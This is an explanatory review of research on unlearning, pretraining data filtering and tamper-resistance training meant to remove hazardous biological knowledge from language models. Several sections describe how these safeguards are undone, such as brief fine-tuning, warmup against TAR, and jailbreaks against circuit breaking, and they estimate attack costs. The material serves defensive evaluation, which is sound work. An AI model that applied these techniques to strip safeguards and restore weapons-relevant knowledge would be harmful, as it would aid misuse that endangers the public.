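A likely reason for these recoveries is that most unlearning losses depend only on the model's outputs. Suppose some neurons raise an answer's score by 6 and others lower it by 1, for a net effect of 5. Training can bring the net effect to zero by weakening the first group from 6 to 1 or by strengthening the second from 1 to 6. The output is the same either way, but in the second case the knowledge is intact, and anything that disturbs the added suppression will bring the answer back.

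In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in real models. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activity by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activity. Influence is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. After unlearning, negative influence had generally grown much more than positive influence had shrunk. They call the neurons that had begun to lower the answer's probability "spurious unlearning neurons".

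They then tested how easily retraining could undo the suppression. Before unlearning, a small Llama model correctly answered 92% of the questions in the forget set, which covered facts about celebrities. Every method reduced this to 0%. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the model got 68% of the others right if it had unlearned by gradient ascent, 53% if by RMU and 18% if by NPO. Retraining on 1,000 general instruction-following examples brought back between 14% and 33%, depending on the method. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore restore some of the knowledge by accident.

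The retain term may make suppressors more likely. A neuron that supports an answer about a dangerous virus may also support answers about harmless ones, so weakening it can raise the retain loss. Training can avoid that increase by adding a new suppressor that becomes active only on the dangerous text.

If suppressors explain why facts come back, preventing them should reduce recovery. Yang and colleagues modified gradient difference by adding a penalty for changes in negative influence, and recovery after retraining on a tenth of the facts fell from 48% to 15%. The model also kept more of its other knowledge than with any rival method. But after the general instruction training, 13% of the facts came back, hardly better than RMU's 14%, and a Qwen model retrained on three-tenths of the facts recovered 29% of the rest. Suppressors explain much of the recovery, but probably not all of it.

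### What would count as removal?

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Jang and Lee tested 12 unlearning methods on a model that sorts pictures into ten classes, including birds. Seven of the methods reduced its recognition of birds to 0%. The researchers then ran each treated model while pushing its bird-related internal features toward the original model's values and well beyond them. Six of the seven models recognized at least 86% of the birds again. The seventh, treated with a method that resets some of the layers, stayed at 0%.

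This is weaker evidence than the retraining experiments. The bird features came from the original model, so the test shows only that the treated model's later layers still respond to them. The treated model may no longer produce them itself. The one success is also ambiguous, because reset layers may no longer process the original model's features correctly. Jang and Lee also caution that other kinds of model may distribute information differently.

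Their most surprising result came from retraining without the forgotten data, which researchers often treat as the ideal that unlearning should approximate. The retrained model had already learned from a huge collection of images before it was trained on the nine classes other than birds. It too went from 0% to over 99% when the researchers restored the features, because leaving birds out of the later training had not undone what the network learned earlier.

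Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, offer a way to make sense of this. Untraining removes the effect of particular examples, and it succeeds if the model matches one trained on everything else. Unlearning, in their sense, removes the whole concept that the examples represent, and it succeeds if the model matches one that never trained on any example of it. Suppose a developer deletes ten papers on a virus from a training set that contains a thousand. A model trained on the rest would still learn about the virus from the other 990, so perfect untraining might change almost nothing. (Yoon and colleagues draw a similar line but want to keep the word "unlearning" for the first of these goals.)

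Removing hazardous knowledge requires meeting the second goal, but researchers often use methods and tests designed for the first. For example, one common privacy test checks whether an outsider can tell that a document was in the training data. A model could pass this test and still retain all the virology in that document because it learned the same material from other sources. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss evidence that gradient ascent and NPO can shift probability from the forbidden answer to paraphrases that contain the same information. That may be acceptable if the aim is to stop a model from reciting a copyrighted page, but not if the aim is to keep it from explaining how to alter a virus.

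The stricter definition is hard to apply. Nobody can list every training document that contributes to a model's understanding of virology, and training a second large model without those documents for comparison would be very expensive. Triantafillou and colleagues also accept that some general abilities can't be traced to a particular set of examples. This is a serious limitation if, as Barez and colleagues warn, a dangerous ability can come from combining harmless facts.

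In practice, researchers test a claim of removal by trying to recover the knowledge. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) set three requirements for such a claim: the model must show little trace of the target knowledge under every attack and at every later time the claim covers, keep enough general ability, and change little in other respects. If researchers have not run one of these tests, the claim is unsupported. The survey also applies this standard to whole systems. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology may still draw on virology papers in a connected database, so testing the model alone can't establish that the product lacks the knowledge.

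### Newer methods and cheaper attacks

Defenders of unlearning can reply that much of this evidence concerns crude methods. A model might stop naming Paris as the capital of France because it has lost that fact, or because it has lost the meaning of the word "capital". In the second case, a little training on other capitals would restore the answer. A more selective method would change only what is specific to the target, leaving less unrelated damage for later training to repair.

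The results for such methods are encouraging. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, compared several of them, including the suppressor penalty and their own method, FDCU. Before each update, FDCU reduces changes to weights that matter for general ability. It also reduces changes to weights that did not support the hazardous answer in the first place, since those are the ones that could turn into suppressors. A competing method, CIR, strips out the parts of an update that hazardous text shares with general text. The researchers then retrained each treated model on a fifth of the forget set. These are the WMDP biology scores for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model:

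| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% | 52.4% |
| Suppressor penalty | 33.5% | 35.2% |
| CIR | 32.4% | 33.4% |
| FDCU | 31.9% | 32.5% |

A separate experiment, on refusing harmful requests, supports the suppressor explanation. With the full method, a small Qwen model refused 91.0% of the requests before retraining and 88.6% after. Without the part that blocks suppressors, it refused 90.5% before and 81.2% after. A developer or an automated search using only the scores from before retraining would have had almost no reason to include that part.

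The same experiment provides some evidence that unlearning does not make models more capable. The researchers applied six methods to each of three models, and all 18 treated models scored lower on MMLU than the originals. Even the best methods lowered the score, though by less than one point.

Gradient ascent requires no understanding of how a model works, but FDCU has to estimate which weights support a particular answer and which support general ability. Someone trying to strengthen an answer could use the same estimates. As unlearning gets better at removing knowledge, it may rely more on techniques that have other uses.

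The retraining in this comparison was also fairly gentle. It made three passes over the data and adjusted small add-on components instead of all the weights, whereas Deeb and Roger searched for the training settings that recovered the most. The half-point difference therefore doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail.

For some purposes, resistance to mild attacks may be enough. A company that lets customers fine-tune its closed model mainly needs the safeguard to survive harmless training, because it can inspect their data and reject anything suspicious. The older methods often don't survive even that, so the newer ones could be an improvement.

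An attacker with an open-weight model can keep trying ways to recover the removed material until one works, or can teach it to the model from scratch. Even perfect removal would not prevent this retraining, and would at best make it as much work as if the model had never known the material.

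## How does filtering pretraining data work, and how much does it remove?

Pretraining data filtering is meant to stop a model from learning hazardous knowledge, whereas most unlearning methods hide knowledge the model already has. The developer scores every document in the training data for how hazardous it looks and discards those above a chosen threshold. To measure the effect, researchers compare the resulting model with one trained on the unfiltered data.

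Any method of scoring documents makes mistakes. A low threshold for removal discards harmless text along with the dangerous text, and a high threshold lets dangerous text through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls this trade-off inevitable. How severe it is depends on how well the software distinguishes dangerous virology from the rest of biology.

### Sorting 410 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues began with a filter that used little enough compute to run on every document. They took about 15,000 scientific papers from the forget set that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP, and used a language model to extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a second round of checks, they had a blocklist of 6,178 terms, such as "viral assembly" and "phlebovirus". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went into the training data without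 further filtering.

The second stage was a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT. The researchers trained it on almost 200,000 labeled documents to estimate the probability that a document contained hazardous knowledge. It processed only the documents that the blocklist had flagged, which reduced the computation needed. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

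The strong filter discards every document the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. Other versions kept a flagged document only if the classifier put the probability of hazard below about 1%. A far more permissive version discarded a document only if the classifier put it above 50%, and this removed 0.94% of documents. If the permissive version identifies hazardous documents roughly correctly, the blocklist alone removes about eight harmless documents for each hazardous one.

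Even with the classifier, the filter removed some plainly harmless text, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about how to protect software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably make many such errors. They deliberately filtered too much so that they would miss as little hazardous text as possible.

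### What the filtered models know

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (roughly, weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last 50 billion tokens were a final phase with more scientific papers and practice questions. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models had no disadvantage from having less text.

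The researchers tested the models on the WMDP biology questions in two formats. The first was ordinary multiple choice, excluding questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The second left the list of options out of the prompt. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing scores about 25% in both formats.

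| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did little or no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. They still beat chance by 9 or 10 points when they could see the options, so they had either learned some of the material or found ways to guess. To check whether the filtered models scored lower just because they were less used to multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave one of them and the unfiltered model extra practice on such questions. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed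 the same.

O'Brien and colleagues report no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Most of these results fit that description, but the blocklist alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Some loss is likely in the several MMLU subjects that cover biology or medicine. Adding the classifier in the final phase restored the MMLU score almost to its original level.

The same filter raised the average of the four general tests by 1.8 points. If that gain is real, it's a small example of spillover through the model route. Nearly all of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Elsewhere the paper reports a LAMBADA score of 51.9% for the unfiltered model, so much of the gain may be noise. The researchers also replaced documents discarded in the final phase with scientific ones that the classifier approved, so any real improvement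 could come from the replacements rather than from removing virology.

### How large is a 33% reduction?

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction relative to chance:

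(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The absolute change is 2.9 percentage points, or about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. It's probably not noise, since each score has a margin of only 0.4 points. But the unfiltered model didn't have much to lose. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

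*k* is then about 12% for an accuracy of 33.7% and about 8% for an accuracy of 30.8%. On this simple assumption, filtering removed the answers to about four questions in every hundred and left the answers to about eight others.

The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues did better by the same measure, removing 42% of the accuracy above chance when the model could see the answer options and all of it when the model couldn't. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and different sets of questions.

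Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, prose or code. The mathematics results were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. The 33% figure comes from one of several thresholds they tried, so the result may look slightly better than it would in a fresh experiment.

Their most useful finding may be about how to choose a filter. They had no labeled documents for comparing classifiers, so they generated some with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its answers to WMDP questions served as harmful documents, and its answers to MMLU chemistry and biology questions served as harmless ones. They then scored most of their classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most of the harmful documents and flags few harmless ones.

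Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules about what counts as harmful, got the best score, 0.96. A much smaller classifier fine-tuned on labeled examples got 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the small classifier. This two-step filter didn't work. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on everything. The small classifier was a better filter on its own.

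Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons: real web pages differ from the synthetic documents, and labeled examples may convey what is harmful better than written rules do. An automated research agent that chose classifiers by F1 score would have picked the wrong one, and could have discovered the mistake only by training models on the filtered data.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards each document as a whole, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. A model can learn from short passages within a document. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some basic French from sentences quoted in its English training documents.

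Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the neighboring subject to protect. Filtering whole documents works poorly for this task because documents often mix medical tokens with other tokens. Only about 23% of the documents in the training data contained no medical tokens, and in the documents that a classifier flagged as medical, only half of the tokens were medical.

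They filtered tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text but don't count toward the loss:

masked loss = average over all tokens of *m* × (−log *p*)

Here −log *p* is the usual prediction loss, and *m* is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. The model still processes a medical word as context for the words after it, but it is never trained to predict that word. In token removal, the researchers also replace each medical token with a placeholder. The model then gets no medical text, but the surrounding sentences make less sense.

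In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams after filtering. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Their answers to ordinary health questions were often absurd. For example, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media when asked how adults usually get botulism.

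A model that lacks this knowledge could be harder to control, since it might not recognize the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for token removal. Once trained to refuse health questions, their token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

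The paper's best-known result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". To calculate it, the researchers measured how badly a filtered model predicts medical text and then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

compute slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that the model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. Both slowdowns grew with model size, because extra computation improved the filtered models' predictions of medical text more slowly than the unfiltered models'.

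The 7,000-fold slowdown refers to training computation. It doesn't mean that the model has 1/7,000 of the medical knowledge, or that an attacker would need 7,000 times the effort to restore it. The figure is also probably an extrapolation. The models in the comparison ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and computation in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size. The smallest model would therefore have used about 1/900 as much computation as the largest, so the curve has to be extended well below the smallest model to reach 1/7,000. The comparison with document filtering is more reliable because a 30-fold slowdown falls within the range of the trained models.

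Token filtering also depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped a small share of the labels, the filter became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then loses some general ability. Filtering also needs to start early, because starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

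### How long does the ignorance last?

Filtering is most valuable for open-weight models if the knowledge is hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the papers in the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained resistant to relearning the material throughout, though not completely. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

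Fine-tuning the filtered model on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring back any hazardous knowledge either, which fits the idea that the model never had most of it. Filtering has a clear advantage here over unlearning, because ordinary instruction training can restore part of what a model seemed to have lost through unlearning.

Still, 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of what the model originally trained on, and the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much fine-tuning. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect the harder part to be finding good text to train on, especially for hazards more serious than those WMDP covers.

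Rathi and Radford instead measured how much medical text a filtered or unlearned model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. Their unlearning method was RMU, which scrambles a model's internal state. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. By this measure, document filtering was only 1.5 times as robust as RMU, while O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times as robust as the safeguards they tested. The two experiments used different subjects, models and definitions of a successful attack, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

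The least encouraging result concerns protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Developers typically release the weights of these models, which are small and therefore easy to modify, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but performed largely as well as before on other proteins.

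As with the language models, the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on sequences from the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and the computing cost about $80 even for the largest model. An attacker who already has the right data may therefore be able to undo the filtering cheaply. An attacker may not even need to change the weights, since O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt.

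### Small models and convenient tests

The language models in these experiments are weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model could answer about half of the WMDP biology questions. On the questions that are hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1, an open model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 65%. Nobody knows whether the same filter would keep a much stronger model near chance.

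The evidence so far suggests that filtering works better as models grow, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or infer missing facts from the ones it has. Their classifier looks for tokens about medicine, so it may miss text that helps a model with medicine without looking medical.

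The WMDP test also suits the blocklist unusually well. The blocklist terms came from papers in a collection that includes the sources of the WMDP questions, so the filter targeted much the same material that the test covers. Developers would find it harder to filter out material about a hazard for which no expert has compiled such a collection.

Medicine is also a convenient stand-in because it is a very large subject. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of their training documents as medical. The knowledge that a developer most wants to remove is much narrower, and all the related material would remain in the data. A model that knows a lot of ordinary virology may need only a few more facts to do harm.

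Filtering may not work for every kind of harm. In some experiments, removing toxic text from the training data made models easier to manipulate into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without knowing precise facts, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad subjects than on narrow behaviors.

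Better experiments could settle some of these questions, but testing each new filter requires training a new model. A single run by O'Brien and colleagues took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and they did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000. They also trained a model with the permissive filter, which removed only 0.94% of documents. Testing that model would help show whether a filter can be both precise and effective, but they left it out of their main tests and released it for others to study. A full-size run costs a frontier developer far more, so in practice the company has to choose a threshold using small models and hope the result carries over.

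### What developers do with their own data

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed or how they checked that it worked.

Public accounts from 2026 are not much more informative. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November, describes removing duplicates, sensitive personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. These steps don't target knowledge of weapons. The report leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs and gives no figure for how much text the existing filters removed.

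Anthropic seems to have become less optimistic about filtering since its published experiment. In 2026 an employee who works on preventing misuse wrote that the company had looked into filtering out information about chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right fit. Removing only the most specific information had a small effect, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Making the model unhelpful for building such weapons would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at looking things up.

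This testimony is important because few people outside such companies can run the experiment at full scale. But it's hard to evaluate, because the employee gave no scores, filter settings or model sizes, and didn't say whether the company had replaced the discarded documents with harmless ones on related subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues did in part of their training. Anthropic can also screen requests to its closed models, so it needs filtering less than a developer that publishes weights.

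A company with a closed model could avoid some of the harm to science by giving trusted users an unrestricted version, as Li and colleagues suggested. Rathi and Radford point out that the developer could make this version by continuing to train the filtered model on the text it had held back, instead of starting from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. The protein results suggest that the difference in expense could be small wherever the attacker can get the same data.

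## How is resistance to tampering built and measured, and what does it cost to undo?

Filtering training data makes a subject harder to restore because the model never learned most of it. A developer can also train a model directly to resist tampering, most obviously by attacking it during training and adjusting it until the attack stops working.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known version is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR starts with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning and runs one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back. The outer loop checks how well the attack worked, adjusts the original model's weights so that a similar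 attack would work less well, and discards the copy. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times to minimize

TAR loss = λ₁ × average tamper loss of the attacked copies + λ₂ × retain loss of the original model

Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights affects a copy 64 steps later would take a lot of computation. TAR instead calculates which change to the attacked copy would most reduce its tamper loss, then applies that change to the original.

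The choice of tamper loss mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues reversed the attacker's own loss, the attack went badly for a few steps and then recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain, with its probability spread evenly over many possible next words, worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attack at all 64 steps.

TAR adapts meta-learning, a technique for finding weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, to find weights from which a model learns one subject slowly. Reversing TAR to speed up learning would mostly reproduce meta-learning, so this safety research borrows from capabilities research more than it contributes to it.

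On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, TAR lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 70.5% to 28.1%. Accuracy averaged only 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 64.9% for a model treated with RMU. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss few developers would accept.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this damage by merging the two loops into one. A single simulated attacker keeps training alongside the main model and periodically restarts from a fresh copy of it. They suggest that ordinary unlearning makes hazardous knowledge dormant, so training can no longer reach it. The attacker reactivates the knowledge, and the method can then erase it from the main model.

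The method's main addition is disruption masking. It changes a weight to help the model forget only if a change in the same direction would also lower the retain loss. In this way it tries to avoid damaging general ability, whereas most unlearning methods cause that damage and then try to repair it.

Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN improved on TAR by 40%, although they compared it with an adapted version of TAR without TAR's initial unlearning stage. Their largest model had about a billion parameters, and the only attack they tried was fine-tuning. They chose each method's settings with an automated search over hundreds of trials, scoring each trial after an attempt to relearn the material, so suppression that was easily undone would not score well.

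### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking works on the model's internal state, as RMU does. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the aim is to make the state that a model enters on harmful text as different as possible from the one it used to enter:

circuit-breaking loss = *a* × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)) on harmful text + *b* × ‖*h* − *h*₀‖ on other text

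As in the RMU loss, *h* is the current state and *h*₀ is the original one. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The circuit-breaking loss changes *h* only until it is at right angles to *h*₀. Any state at right angles will do, so the developer doesn't have to tune the distance to a fixed target, as with RMU. The model then tends to produce nonsense partway through a harmful answer.

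Circuit breaking works very well against prompts. Across ten test conditions, most of them jailbreaks, it cut the average share of harmful requests that succeeded against a Llama model from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no change in how well the model held a conversation. The researchers also made a version called Cygnet, which combines circuit breaking with other ways of controlling internal states. Cygnet scored 71.9 on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 68.8 for the original model. Circuit breaking alone lowered the score slightly, so the gain must come from the rest of Cygnet's method. Still, a safety project produced a more capable model, which is spillover through the model route.

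None of those attacks changed the model's weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several protected models, harmful requests succeeded 84.8% of the time against the circuit-breaking model and 72.5% of the time against one with ordinary refusal training. The rate for TAR was 63.9%, which is better but still not safe.

### What independent tests found

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to the same Llama model and attacked the results in 11 ways. Five of the attacks searched for prompts, and six altered the model's weights or internal activity. These are some of their results, with hazardous knowledge measured by WMDP biology:

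| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (0 to 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Only TAR withstood tampering, but the resulting model had trouble producing fluent sentences. Attackers recovered more than 30 percentage points of lost performance against every method that preserved general ability, using at most 16 fine-tuning steps and 128 examples. A single step recovered more than 25 points against six of the eight methods.

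The last column is a common way of summarizing how well unlearning worked:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

Circuit breaking lowers WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, for a nearly perfect score of 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96. But the formula doesn't include performance after an attack. An automated research agent that maximized this score would choose circuit breaking, even though a brief attack restores most of the lost accuracy.

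TAR's robustness also depended on how the attacker fine-tuned the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks on a released TAR model, using the original code. They changed only the order of the training examples, which the code had kept fixed, and ran each attack five times. At least one run of each attack raised WMDP biology accuracy above 60%, close to the level before unlearning.

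They then looked at why the attacks sometimes failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced enormous updates that seemed to wreck the model before it could learn anything. An attacker can avoid this with warmup, a routine technique that starts with very small updates and gradually increases them. With 100 steps of warmup, the attack worked consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected one tamper loss because it disrupted only the start of an attack, but their final method seems to have much the same weakness.

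Fine-tuning TAR on its own retain set, which should contain nothing hazardous, also restored much of the lost accuracy. An earlier version of TAR scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Both results suggest that TAR suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

### Averages, worst cases and units

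Tamirisa and colleagues reported the average result over many attacks, while Qi and colleagues reported the attacker's best result from several tries. The best result matters more for an open-weight model, because an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the version that works. The number of attacks can also overstate how varied the tests were. In the version of TAR that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same dataset with different training settings.

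Qi and colleagues compare measuring tamper resistance to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. Anyone who claims that a model resists tampering should likewise specify which tools the attacker has and how much they can use them.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the amount of tampering a model can withstand. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that they count fine-tuning steps, tokens, computation or effort. Steps are an especially poor unit because one step can process a few examples or several hundred. The same paper finds that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while tests by other researchers have generally found that defenses added after pretraining fail within several hundred steps.

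A test that covers only fine-tuning also misses easier attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that someone running an open-weight model on their own computer may not need to change its weights, since they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity instead. Such attacks are a more serious problem for methods that hide knowledge than for methods that keep a model from learning it.

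### Suppression during pretraining

*Open Technical Problems* suggests that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers applied them during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests a simple version of this idea by filtering documents out of the pretraining data and then using some of them to train the model in the opposite direction.

The researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones until they had cut 20% of all tokens. They trained the model normally on the remaining 80%, but after every 50 steps they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, which made up 5% of the original tokens. The ordinary steps that followed repaired much of the damage that gradient ascent did to other knowledge. The gradient ascent steps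 added about 2% to the computation.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. For comparison, they tried filtering individual tokens and applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering alone |
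|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M | 0.17M | 0.16M | 0.39M | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12M | 0.17M | 0.18M | 0.47M | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 0.16M | 0.18M | 1.58M | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10M | 0.15M | 0.23M | 2.09M | 20 |

The timing seems to matter more than the loss function. At 521 million parameters, the researchers also tried gradient ascent after pretraining, on the same medical documents. This made the model only 1.06 times as resistant as filtering alone did, compared with 14 times for gradient ascent during pretraining.

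The loss of other knowledge was fairly small. In the largest model, DETER reduced biology knowledge somewhat more than filtering alone did, and it barely changed how well the model predicted general text. The models with filtering alone predicted general text slightly better than the unfiltered ones, probably because more of their training was on it. DETER removed this small spillover through the model route.

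An optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, keeps a running record of past updates. When the two kinds of step shared a record, the finished model looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the additional damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing a record also made the model much worse at biology, and keeping separate records avoided most of this harm. Developers often train one model toward several goals, so they might use this result in work unrelated to removing knowledge.

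Although the ratio of 20 is impressive, both token counts are tiny. The largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million is about 0.01% of its pretraining. Each step of the attack processed about 41,000 tokens, so DETER lasted about 51 steps and filtering alone lasted two or three. With so few steps, the exact ratio is not very informative. The fine-tuning would take about a minute on one modern chip and cost a few cents, although an attacker would also have to pay to search for good settings.

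These figures can't be compared directly with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models had not fully recovered after 300 million tokens, because the two teams measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer difficult questions about dangerous biology, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict ordinary medical papers. A model can pick up the style and common vocabulary of such papers long before it learns much medicine. The DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered ones when both could predict PubMed papers equally well.

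The trend is also uncertain because it rests on four model sizes, each pretrained once, and on a subject that isn't hazardous. The largest model used a weaker suppression setting than the others, which probably makes the trend look less steep.

### Putting a price on an attack

Attackers would most naturally measure the cost of an attack in money. At $6 per chip-hour, a fairly high price, the 17-hour attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on two chips would cost about $200. Undoing the filtering completely would cost more, but $200 is a reasonable starting estimate. It remains unclear whether the cost would be high enough for a larger model and whether it would stay high.

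A simple way to model the effect of size is

*C* = *C*₀ × (*N* / *N*₀)^*k*

where *C* is the cost of undoing the safeguard on a model with *N* parameters, and *C*₀ is the known cost for a model with *N*₀ parameters. Here *C*₀ is $200 and *N*₀ is 7 billion. The exponent *k* determines how fast the cost grows with size. If larger models need the same number of fine-tuning tokens, *k* is about 1, because each token takes proportionally more computation. If larger models also need more tokens, *k* is above 1.

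The same attack also gets cheaper over time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each year, computing hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together these would cut costs by a factor of 4.2 a year. Over three years, costs would fall by a factor of 2.7 (1.4³) from hardware alone and 74 (4.2³) from both.

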